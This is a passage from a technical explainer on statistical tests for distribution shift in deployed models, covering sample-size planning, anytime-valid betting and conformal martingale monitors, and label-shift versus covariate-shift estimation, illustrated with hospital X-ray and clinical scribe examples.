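A monitor that should not raise alarms over trivial changes needs the robust version. The equivalence version suits a hospital that wants positive evidence that a new scanner's images resemble the old ones, since failing to reject in an ordinary test doesn't provide that evidence. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* constructs two equivalence tests from MMD. The test based on a normal approximation has more power, but it can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the margin is small. The bootstrap test sets its threshold by resampling, which controls that error better but gives less power.

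The accuracy test can be made to tolerate small shifts by raising its rejection threshold. Suppose a team decides to ignore any shift that lets a classifier reach at most 52% accuracy. With 10,000 held-out points, the threshold becomes 0.52 + 1.645 · √(0.52 × 0.48/10,000), or about 52.8%, compared with 50.8% for the ordinary test. A rejection shows that P and Q differ by more than the margin. The shift may still exceed the margin when the test doesn't reject, since a better classifier might have scored higher.

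Choosing θ is harder for MMD. The value of MMD depends on the kernel width and shrinks with dimension, so a margin of 0.01 that is strict in one representation may be meaningless in another. A team can set θ by simulating the largest shift it would tolerate and computing the resulting MMD. Even then, the margin reflects only the size of the change in the data, and a small change can greatly affect a model's performance if it involves certain patients.

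### The reference sample can be too small

Monitoring plans usually concentrate on the deployment sample. Ba points out that the reference sample sets a limit of its own. For a shift of size D, a reference sample of n points and a deployment sample of m, the required m is approximately

m = c²nV₂ / (nD² − c²V₁),

where V₁ and V₂ measure the variability of a single reference and deployment observation, and c is 2.80 for a two-sided test at level 0.05 with power 0.8. If nD² is no larger than c²V₁, no deployment sample is large enough, because the uncertainty about P alone is enough to hide the shift.

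Ba derives the rule for divergences between categorical distributions, but the same algebra works for a difference in shares. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of reference X-rays, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 12%. Then D = 0.02, V₁ = 0.10 × 0.90 and V₂ = 0.12 × 0.88.

| Reference X-rays | New X-rays needed |
|---|---|
| 1,700 | no number is enough |
| 2,000 | 17,700 |
| 5,000 | 3,200 |
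| 50,000 | 2,150 |
| unlimited | 2,070 |

For a fixed total number of cases, splitting them roughly equally between the two samples gives the most power. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026), which simulated tests for credit-risk models, found the highest power when both samples were large and about equal. But reference data are usually easier to get than new cases, so it makes sense to collect several times as many reference cases as the deployment sample will contain. Collecting more than that adds little power.

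### Planning by simulation

None of these formulas covers a deep kernel on image embeddings with a threshold set by permutation. For such a test, the practical method is to create the shift and count how often the test detects it. Reddi and colleagues list the basic steps for estimating power in this way. A hospital could adapt them to X-rays as follows:

1. Write down the shifts that matter and the smallest size of each that would call for action, such as 10% of images coming from a new scanner.
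2. Divide the archive by patient into separate pools, one for fitting the representation, one for reference samples and one for simulated deployment samples.
3. Pick a sample size, draw a reference sample and a shifted deployment sample, and run the entire test, including any training and the permutations.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, say 500 times. The share of rejections estimates the power, with a standard error of about two percentage points when the power is near 0.8.
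5. Do the same without a shift to check the false alarm rate.
6. Increase the sample size until the power reaches 0.8 for every shift on the list.
7. At that size, simulate a shift too small to matter. If the test usually rejects, add a margin.

If the power stays low at every feasible sample size, the remaining options are a larger reference sample, a different representation or a list of shifts that are easier to detect. The dilution rule saves some computation. A quadratic-time MMD test that needs 300 images when half are shifted will need about 25 times as many, or 7,500, when a tenth are shifted.

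The result is reliable only to the extent that the simulated shift resembles the real one. High power against added noise is weak evidence of power against a new scanner, so real images from another hospital are a better test than artificial distortions. Runs drawn from a small archive also share many of the same images. If the archive holds 2,000 images and every run draws 1,000 of them, the runs overlap heavily, and 500 repetitions contain much less information than the standard error implies.

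The sample size also determines how long the hospital has to wait for a result. At 200 X-rays a day, the 3,200 new images in the example above take 16 days to arrive. A test that needs the full batch can't raise an alarm before then, even if the scanner changed on the first morning and the shift is far larger than the hospital planned for.

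## How can a data stream be tested continuously without piling up false alarms?

A hospital that cannot wait 16 days for a full batch could test each day's X-rays as they arrive. If it runs independent tests at level 0.05 and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year it should expect about 18 false alarms. If it instead pools all the data so far and repeats the test every day, the results are correlated, so the probability of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but for a standard test at a fixed level it still approaches 1 as monitoring continues.

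A Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests in advance. A hospital that plans to monitor its data indefinitely could instead test on day t at level α/(t(t + 1)), because these levels add up to α over an endless series of days. With α = 0.05, the level drops to 0.0009 by day 7, and from then on a permutation test with 999 shuffles cannot reject, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Separate daily tests also fail to combine evidence across days. A p-value of 0.1 on one day is weak evidence of a shift. Thirty in a row would be overwhelming evidence, but none of the thirty tests would reject.

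### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

An anytime-valid test carries evidence forward from one observation to the next and still bounds the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. The usual construction is a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of M₀ = 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Before each new input Y_t arrives, the gambler chooses a payoff function b_t that is never negative. The input then multiplies the wealth:

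M_t = M_(t−1) · b_t(Y_t).

If nothing has changed, the bets must not favour the gambler, which means the expected value of b_t(Y_t), given all earlier data, can be at most 1. Within this rule, the gambler may use the earlier data in any way to choose the next bet.

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck. If nothing has changed,

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

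To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 20. No sequence of fair or unfavourable bets can raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would eventually push the expected wealth above 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α = 20 thus has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks it. The wealth is an e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if nothing has changed.

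Suppose half of a hospital's reference X-rays are brighter than some cut-off. The gambler's bet multiplies the wealth by 1.44 if the next image is brighter and by 0.56 if it is not. The average of the two is 1, so the bet is fair. Now a new scanner raises the share of bright images to 72%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

0.72 · ln 1.44 + 0.28 · ln 0.56 ≈ 0.10

per image. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm comes after about 30 images. These payoffs are the best possible ones for a rise to exactly 72%, because each is the new probability divided by the old one (0.72/0.5 and 0.28/0.5). A gambler who doesn't know the new share has to learn it from the stream and loses some wealth in the process.

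### Betting on pairs

The example assumes that the hospital knows the exact share of bright images under P. Usually it has only a reference sample. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, therefore pair each new input Y_t with a fresh reference input X_t. Before seeing the pair, the gambler picks a function g_t with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and a stake λ_t. The pair then multiplies the wealth by

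1 + λ_t · (g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t)).

If P = Q, swapping the two members of a pair doesn't change the pair's distribution, so g_t(X_t) − g_t(Y_t) averages zero for any choice of g_t. If P ≠ Q, the best choice is a witness function, which the gambler estimates from earlier pairs. In the MMD version, the estimate comes from the kernel, as in the batch test. The test needs no permutations, and the sample size adjusts to the shift because the wealth grows faster when the difference between P and Q is larger.

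The bets can also come from a classifier that predicts which of the two samples each new point belongs to. Shekhar and Ramdas credit Lhéritier and Cazals with sequential tests of this kind from 2018 and 2019. With equal numbers from both samples, a prediction that gives probability p̂ to the correct answer can multiply the wealth by 2p̂. If P = Q, each point is equally likely to have come from either sample, so the average multiplier is 1. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and always gives its prediction a probability of 0.6, the log-wealth grows by an average of 0.020 per point, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 points. That is close to the 153 held-out points that the batch accuracy test needs for a power of 0.8. The sequential version doesn't need a separate test set, because each point tests the classifier before joining its training data.

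Pairing uses up one reference input for every new one. At 200 X-rays a day, an archive of 10,000 lasts 50 days. Drawing from the archive repeatedly would mean comparing new X-rays with the archive's distribution instead of P. Given a long enough stream, the test would eventually detect the difference between the archive's distribution and P, even if new X-rays still came from P.

### Conformal test martingales

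A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets. Conformal test martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, need neither a second stream nor knowledge of P. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses them to decide when a model needs retraining.

The user first chooses a function that gives each observation a score, such as an image's distance from the nearest training image. The newest observation's conformal p-value is the share of all scores so far, from the reference sample and the stream, that are lower than its own, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, and the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever P is. The gambler bets against the p-values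 being independent and uniform.

The betting scheme of Vovk and colleagues multiplies wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where p is the latest p-value. It splits the starting wealth equally among ε = 1, which gains from high p-values, ε = −1, which gains from low ones, and ε = 0, which makes no bet. At every step it redistributes 1% of the total wealth equally among the three, so that it can later switch between betting on high and low p-values.

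They tested the method on a model trained to predict the quality of white wines, with a stream that switched to red wines after about 1,100 white ones. With scores based on prediction errors, the median delay before an alarm ranged from 55 to 720 red wines, depending on the model and the score. When the score was the distance to the nearest training wine, which requires no quality ratings, the median delay was 29 red wines. But that score also reacts to changes that leave the predictions accurate. A team that gets labels promptly can bet on the model's errors instead. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted martingales that tolerate covariate shift.

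### When shifted data join the reference sample

After a shift, the new observations enter the pool that later ones are ranked against. Suppose there are 1,000 reference scores and every shifted score is higher than all of them. The p-values are close to 1 at first, but the expected p-value falls to 0.75 after 1,000 shifted observations and to 0.55 after 10,000. In some of the wine experiments, the wealth stopped growing for this reason.

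Early shifts are the hardest to detect. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the shift is present from the first observation, so the whole stream is exchangeable and the wealth doesn't grow. When the shift came slightly later, the test detected it in only a small fraction of the paper's 50 runs, even though the shift lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

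Ranking every new score against a fixed reference sample avoids the contamination but makes the p-values dependent. With 100 reference scores, the average rank of unshifted data typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 because of which images happened to be sampled. A gambler who learns the direction of this error can keep profiting from it, so the wealth eventually crosses any threshold even if nothing has changed.

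Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, add a penalty that cancels this profit. Apart from a scaling constant, their payoff is

1 + η(p̂ − 0.5) − |η| · ε, where ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Here p̂ is the share of the n reference scores at or below the new one, and η is the stake, which is negative for a bet on low ranks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reference sample's cumulative shares are all within ε of the true ones. For δ = 0.1, ε is 0.12 with 100 reference scores and 0.039 with 1,000. The wealth grows only if the average rank differs from 0.5 by more than ε. If that excess is Δ, the expected delay in detecting a shift that occurs at the start is at most of order (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ)).

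Shaer and colleagues tried the test on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. It detected the corruptions sooner than a test with a growing reference sample, provided it had at least about 500 reference images.

The guarantee holds only if the reference sample produces a correct band. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) shows that the chance of ever raising a false alarm, averaged over reference samples, is at most α + (1 − α)δ, which is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The actual rate stayed below 5% in the paper's experiments, so the added (1 − α)δ seems larger than necessary.

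Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, replace the penalty with exact odds. The n reference scores divide the line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the t-th new score falls into gap j with probability

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores in that gap. With three reference scores, for example, the first new score has a 1/4 chance of landing in each of the four gaps. If it lands in the top gap, the next one has a 2/5 chance of doing the same, because that gap is probably a wide one. Bets at these odds are fair, so the overall chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α for any sample size.

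The difference is greatest when the reference sample is small. Kuang and Xia monitored corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, again using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. The table shows how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of 150 trials.

| Reference images | Exact odds | Growing reference sample | Fixed sample with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not reached within 5,000 |
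| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

With 1,000 reference scores from a normal distribution, the advantage over the penalised test was much smaller, at 10% to 23% fewer observations.

All three methods in the table bet on the average rank, so they miss changes that leave it at 0.5. When the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1 to 1.5, they detected almost none of these shifts within 1,000 observations, while a bet on the distance from the median detected nearly all of them. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two kinds of bet lowers log-wealth by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which would delay the alarm in the brightness example by about seven images.

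Exact odds don't remove the dilution completely, because they adapt to the stream. For a shift at the start, the expected payoff halves after about n observations. Kuang and Xia also prove a limit on every betting scheme, because even an endless stream, which reveals Q exactly, adds no information about P. With 20 reference scores from a normal distribution and a shift of half a standard deviation, no test that is valid for every P can detect the shift more than 72% of the time.

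### Shifts that come late

The gambler's wealth shrinks while the data haven't shifted. In the brightness example, the log-wealth falls by about 0.11 per image as long as the share of bright images stays at 50%. After 1,000 images without a shift, the gambler needs about 1,070 shifted images to recover the starting wealth.

Shaer and colleagues reduce this loss by placing no bet when the estimated best stake is small, but the delay still grows. Liu, Prinster and Orabona measured the delay for a mean shift of one standard deviation. The penalised test's median delay was 24 observations when the shift was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 unchanged observations. The bound that Kuang and Xia prove for their own method also grows, roughly with the square root of the time before the shift.

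The remedy of Liu, Prinster and Orabona is to start a new gambler at every observation. They divide the initial wealth of 1 into infinitely many shares, and the share for observation s stays in cash until then. Its size is

π_s = ln 2 · (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)).

These shares add up to 1, so the total is still the wealth of a single gambler and Ville's inequality applies. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing, but begins with only π_s and needs an extra ln(1/π_s) of log-wealth to trigger the alarm. This extra amount grows slowly as s increases, because the shares shrink only slightly faster than 1/s. The table gives approximate delays in the brightness example for gamblers who already know the right bet.

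| Images before the shift | Delay with one gambler | Delay with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 140 | 110 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 10,800 | 170 |

In practice, each gambler has to learn how to bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona treat this as an investment problem with three assets: cash, a bet on high ranks and a bet on low ranks. Each gambler holds an average of all possible fixed portfolios, weighted by what each portfolio would have earned so far. The method's only settings to tune are α and δ. On ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference images, its median detection delay after 8,000 clean images was 51, compared with 245 for the penalised test.

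They also prove that some growth is unavoidable. If t₀ is the number of observations before the shift, no test with a bounded chance of ever raising a false alarm can keep its delay below the order of ln t₀ for all t₀, even when P and Q are known exactly. This is because the total false alarm probability α must be spread over an unlimited number of observations. If the period between observations t and 2t is divided into short windows, their false alarm probabilities add up to at most α, so at least one window has a probability of at most α divided by the number of windows. An alarm in that window requires evidence of order ln(t/α), and each shifted observation adds on average only the KL divergence between Q and P, which is 0.10 in the brightness example.

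*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) presents a method that keeps a growing reference sample and has a detection delay of about ln t₀ divided by the KL divergence. The paper shows that older conformal martingales can have delays proportional to t₀. Its optimality result applies to late shifts, when the pool has enough unshifted observations to limit contamination.

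### A bounded chance of any false alarm, or a bounded rate

The logarithmic penalty disappears if the user accepts an occasional false alarm. The guarantee is then a minimum average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure achieves this by starting a new gambler with a full unit of wealth at each observation and adding up all the gamblers' wealth. The older CUSUM procedure uses the wealth of the richest gambler instead of the sum.

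If nothing has changed, no gambler expects a profit, so the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of units paid in. An alarm raised when the total reaches c therefore comes after at least c observations on average. An e-detector is any non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time, when nothing has changed, is at most the expected stopping time.

At 200 X-rays a day, a threshold of 73,000 means an average of at least a year between false alarms. Since ln 73,000 is about 11.2, the alarm in the brightness example comes after roughly 112 shifted images, whether the shift happens in the first week or the tenth year. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that standard conformal versions of these procedures can react more slowly, with a delay that grows with the square root of the required run length. They construct versions whose delay grows only with the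 logarithm.

The two guarantees are incompatible. A detector with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider it appropriate to bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm when one would be unacceptable, and to bound the average run length when users can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

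A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise a false alarm early. For example, one that stops immediately half the time and after 20,000 observations otherwise has an average run length of about 10,000. The procedures of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas rule this out because they limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations to at most m/c. With c = 10,000, that chance is at most 10% in the first 1,000 observations.

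A bounded run length seems the better choice for a hospital that keeps a monitor running for years and can investigate an alarm within a day. Bounding the chance of any false alarm makes more sense if an alarm automatically withdraws the model from use. That bound covers only one run, however, because resetting the monitor after an alarm starts a new test with its own false alarm chance of α.

### Learning what to bet on

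Most of these monitors need the user to fix a score in advance. A narrow score, such as whether a restaurant review mentions parking, is sensitive to one change but misses others, while a broad one, such as distance from the average embedding, responds only weakly to many changes. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the gambler change the score after every observation.

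At each step, the gambler uses the stream so far to propose a witness function f_t that should be higher after the change than before it. The return r_t on the next input is f_t(Y_t) minus the average of f_t over m calibration inputs from before the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts total is then

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) · (1 + λr_t),

with a stake of λ = 0.5 in their experiments and an alarm at 1/α. The calibration inputs must play no part in choosing f_t.

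The bets are not exactly fair, because the average over the calibration inputs only approximates the true average under P. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit as m grows. In simulations without a shift, 30 calibration inputs were enough, but 10 were too few for a target of 10,000 observations. These averages are taken over many calibration sets, whereas a hospital has only one, which may be unrepresentative. Still, for a target of 300, the whole distribution of false alarm times with 30 inputs was similar to that of a detector that used the true average.

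The simplest way for the gambler to find a witness function uses embeddings. The gambler looks for the point in the stream where the average embeddings before and after it differ most, then trains a logistic regression to distinguish the earlier inputs from the later ones. The classifier's output becomes the next witness function. If nothing has changed, the classifier fits noise, which gives the gambler no advantage because the next input wasn't used in training.

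A second version uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to find changes that people can understand:

1. The language model lists key phrases for each past input.
2. A clustering program groups the phrases into 25 topics, and a statistical method finds a provisional change point and the topics whose frequency changed most.
3. The language model turns those topics into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere.
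4. It answers the questions for every past input, and the statistical method selects up to four questions and a final change point.

The answers replace the embedding as the classifier's input. An ensemble averages the totals of the two versions, which preserves the false alarm guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues compared these with monitors that used a fixed score, such as the distance from the average embedding or the similarity to a written description of a shift.

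| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | white crowns rise from 30% to 95% | ensemble, then questions |
| Notes from a clinical AI scribe | software update | ensemble and embeddings |

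On the reviews, the question-based monitor detected the shift only slightly later than a monitor given the shift's true direction in the embedding. A fixed monitor given a correct written description of the shift was slow to detect it, so even a correct guess about what will change can be hard to turn into a useful score.

A clinical AI scribe drafts notes of a consultation, which the clinician then edits and signs. On 25 February 2026, the vendor of the scribe used in rheumatology at the University of California, San Francisco, updated it without disclosing what had changed. Zhou and colleagues had 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it. Each observation was the set of differences between the draft and the signed note. They built test streams by drawing notes from the two groups, and every adaptive monitor detected the update sooner than the fixed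 ones.

The learned questions showed how the update had changed the drafts. Across 18 streams, 46 of the 72 final questions concerned unneeded content in the drafts or its removal by the clinician. On average, the answer to these was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it. For the 21 questions about missing or incorrect clinical content, the average rose from 56% to 61%. Many rheumatologists reported that the new drafts were better structured and contained less unnecessary information. The agreement between their reports and the questions is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhou and colleagues had used the reports to define the themes into which they sorted the questions. Still, the shift seems to have been mostly an improvement, which an alarm alone would not have shown.

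Monitoring a typical scribe stream cost $13.59 in language model fees. It has to begin with a period in which nothing changes, which was 75 notes in this case. The language model must also stay the same, since a silent update by its provider could look like a shift in the data. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms only for the monitors that didn't use a language model and argued that the same guarantee covers the others. Their fixed monitors used conformal p-values with a growing reference sample, so the comparison doesn't show how the adaptive monitors would perform against restarted portfolios or exact odds.

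### Correlated observations

Nearly all these guarantees assume that the observations are independent, or at least exchangeable, when nothing has changed. Hospital data often violate this assumption, because several images in a row may come from one patient and the mix of patients varies with the time of day and the season.

Suppose half of the X-rays are still bright, as before, but each now has a 72% chance of being on the same side of the cut-off as the previous one. A gambler bets that each image will match the last, multiplying their wealth by 1.44 if it does and by 0.56 if it doesn't. This adds an average of 0.10 to their log-wealth per image, so the alarm comes after about 30 images, even though the share of bright images is still exactly 50%. A monitor can exploit such patterns more easily when it has more freedom to learn from past data.

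Shaer and colleagues ran their test on a stream in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus random noise. The distribution of the values stays constant over time, and their average rank against the reference sample is 0.5. The test still rejected its null hypothesis, sooner than the two competing methods did. That is a success for a test of independence, but a hospital that only wants to know about new scanners would count it as a false alarm.

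One precaution is to keep a single image per patient or treat each examination as one observation, as Roschewitz and colleagues did when they shuffled mammograms. Accounting for differences between days or seasons requires longer units of observation. If a whole day counts as one observation, an alarm that requires 30 observations takes a month. Shuffling the images within each day doesn't help, because images from the same day remain more alike than images from different days.

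When a second stream is available, pairing the two can prevent seasonal change from causing false alarms. Shekhar and Ramdas extend their test to distributions that vary over time. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to an old and a new scanner, both streams undergo the same seasonal changes, and a bet on the difference remains fair as long as the scanners produce equivalent images. The test can detect a difference between the scanners, but not a change in the patients that affects both streams.

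A hospital can also replay archived images in their original order and count the alarms. This will show whether a monitor raises an alarm every weekend, but a year of archived images cannot confirm a rate of one false alarm a year, because it provides only one run of that length.

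## How does label shift differ from covariate shift, and can a test tell them apart?

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but the right correction depends on which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels has moved. That distribution can be written as a product in two ways, and each assumption keeps one factor from the reference distribution:

covariate shift: q(x, y) = q(x) · p(y | x)

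label shift: q(x, y) = q(y) · p(x | y).

Covariate shift changes how common each input is, and label shift changes how common each class is. The two assumptions rarely hold together, because the ratio q(x, y)/p(x, y) depends only on x under covariate shift and only on y under label shift. If every input can occur with every label, a ratio that meets both conditions must be constant, which means p and q are the same distribution.

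*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) argues that the direction of cause and effect suggests whether covariate shift or label shift is plausible. The paper assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. If the input causes the label, the mechanism is p(y | x), and a new mix of inputs gives no reason to expect it to change, which points to covariate shift. If the label causes the input, as when the intention to write a 7 produces the handwritten image, the mechanism is p(x | y), which points to label shift.

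In diagnosis, as in handwriting, the label usually causes the features, since diseases cause symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia epidemic, when a person with a cough is more likely to have pneumonia even though the disease causes the same cough as before. Assuming covariate shift would wrongly hold that probability fixed.

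Whether a shift is label shift or covariate shift depends on how patients reach a hospital as well as on the causal direction. If family doctors refer patients to a clinic based only on a test result, patients who test positive have the same risk of disease at the clinic as elsewhere. This is covariate shift, even though the disease causes the test result. An unobserved variable that affects both inputs and labels can violate the assumptions of both label shift and covariate shift.

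### Two corrections for the same data

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. The share of positive results is then 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%. In deployment, the share rises to 30.5%, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill.

Under label shift, the test's two error rates stay fixed. If π is the new prevalence, then 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.305, so π = 30%. Under covariate shift, the risk of disease stays fixed at 67% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. The new prevalence is then 0.305 × 0.67 + 0.695 × 0.012, or about 21%.

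| | Reference | Deployment, label shift | Deployment, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 13.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Patients with the disease | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| Disease after a positive result | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Disease after a negative result | 1.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Ill patients who test positive | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 5% | 5% | 13% |
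| Wrong results | 5.5% | 6.5% | 11.0% |

Collecting more test results would not help, because the expected positive rate is exactly 30.5% under both explanations. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that knowing p(x, y) and q(x) exactly is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment, unless further assumptions single out one q(y | x). Their example has two classes with normally distributed inputs and a change in the mix of the two. A method that estimates the error correctly under covariate shift gets it wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

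### Black box shift estimation

The calculation that gave 30% extends to any number of classes and any fixed classifier. Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. Since ŷ depends only on x, label shift leaves the probability of each prediction within each true class unchanged. Summing over the true classes gives

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) · q(y = j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i, y = j) · wⱼ,

where wⱼ = q(y = j)/p(y = j) is the factor by which class j has become more common. In matrix form this is μ = Cw. The confusion matrix C holds the joint frequencies of predicted and true classes, which the user estimates from labelled reference data that the classifier did not train on. The vector μ holds the shares of the predicted classes in deployment and needs no labels. For the disease test, the equations are

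0.305 = 0.090 w₁ + 0.045 w₀

0.695 = 0.010 w₁ + 0.855 w₀,

and the solution is w₁ = 3 for ill patients and w₀ = 0.78 for healthy ones. Lipton and colleagues call this black box shift estimation, because it uses only the classifier's predictions. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated as long as C is invertible. Epidemiologists used the two-class version in the 1960s to estimate prevalence from imperfect screening tests.

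The user can also correct the model with these weights, either by retraining it with each reference example weighted by the w of its class, or by multiplying each predicted class probability by its w and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a positive result, rescaling 0.67 × 3 and 0.33 × 0.78 raises the probability from 67% to 89%. Under covariate shift, the weights would be q(x)/p(x) instead.

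The same equation shows why a test on predicted labels is enough to detect label shift. Without a shift, every wⱼ equals 1. If C is invertible, no other w produces the reference shares of predictions, so the shares change exactly when the label frequencies do. Lipton and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing some of the fives from one sample. With half of the fives gone, a KS test on the classifier's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the images and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels. If the label shift assumption is false, a rejection still shows that the inputs have changed, but the estimated weights may be meaningless.

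### When the confusion matrix is nearly singular

Let n be the number of labelled reference points, m the number of unlabelled deployment points and k the number of classes. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is zero when C has no inverse. The error therefore depends on both sample sizes. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, show for two classes that no method can avoid this, because the worst-case squared error cannot shrink faster than the larger of 1/n and 1/m. A million unlabelled X-rays can't make up for a few hundred labelled ones.

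A small σ can make the estimate useless. Suppose a poor test is positive for 55% of ill patients and 50% of healthy ones. The estimated prevalence is (share positive − 0.50)/0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share of positives becomes an error of 20 points in the prevalence. If the error rates are known exactly, the standard error with 1,000 new patients is about 32 points, compared with 1.7 points for the original test, where the denominator is 0.85. A rare class also makes σ small, because even for a perfect classifier σ is only as large as the frequency of the rarest class.

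Lipton and colleagues suggest using predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes, which helps if the classifier never ranks a rare class first. They also suggest merging classes that the classifier confuses, which gives up those classes' separate frequencies but may make the others' frequencies possible to estimate. Their algorithm sets negative weights to zero and makes no correction if σ is below a chosen limit. They recommend correcting only after a test has detected a shift, since noisy weights can harm a model that needed no correction.

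The main alternative is maximum likelihood, which an iterative procedure can compute. The procedure starts from the old class frequencies, uses them to calculate each new patient's probability of disease, averages these probabilities to get a new prevalence, and repeats with that prevalence. In the example, the prevalence goes from 10% to 21%, 27%, 29% and eventually 30%. The first step gives the covariate shift answer because it still uses the old risk for each result. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that this approach tolerates some contamination. If a small share of the new inputs comes from an unrelated source, the error this causes depends on the size of that share, whatever those inputs look like.

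### What unlabelled data can rule out

Under label shift, q(x) must be a mixture of the known class distributions p(x | y), and only the proportions can change. For the disease test, the share of positive results must therefore lie between 5% and 90%. A more detailed result, such as one that divides positives into weak and strong, makes it possible to detect more violations of the assumption.

| Result | Ill patients | Healthy patients | Mixture with 30% ill | Observed in deployment |
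|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 10% | 95% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Weak positive | 30% | 4% | 11.8% | 25.0% |
| Strong positive | 60% | 1% | 18.7% | 5.5% |

The share of negative results implies a prevalence of 30%, but the observed shares of weak and strong results don't match that prevalence. With enough patients, this mismatch rules out pure label shift.

Vaz and colleagues test for label shift using a continuous score, such as a classifier's predicted probability. They find the mixture of the two reference class distributions closest to the deployment distribution and use the remaining distance as the test statistic. They set the threshold by simulating samples for which the mixture assumption holds. Lipton and colleagues suggest a kernel version, which weights each reference input by the estimated ŵ of its class and computes the MMD between the weighted reference sample and the deployment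 sample. If label shift explains the change, the distance should be no larger than sampling error.

In simulations by Vaz and colleagues, the test kept its false alarm rate at 5% and usually had high power when the label shift assumption failed. But it can't detect every failure. In one simulation, the scores of healthy patients drifted until they matched those of ill patients. The deployment scores then looked exactly like those of a population in which everyone was ill, although the true prevalence was 60%. Label shift allows any mix of healthy and ill patients, including one in which everyone is ill, so the test had no basis for rejecting it.

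No such test exists for covariate shift. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) points out that covariate shift can produce any q(x) that puts no probability on inputs that were impossible under P. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) calls covariate shift an untestable assumption. Unlabelled data can therefore be evidence against label shift but can never confirm it. Ruling out label shift doesn't establish covariate shift either, because p(y | x) may have changed in some other way.

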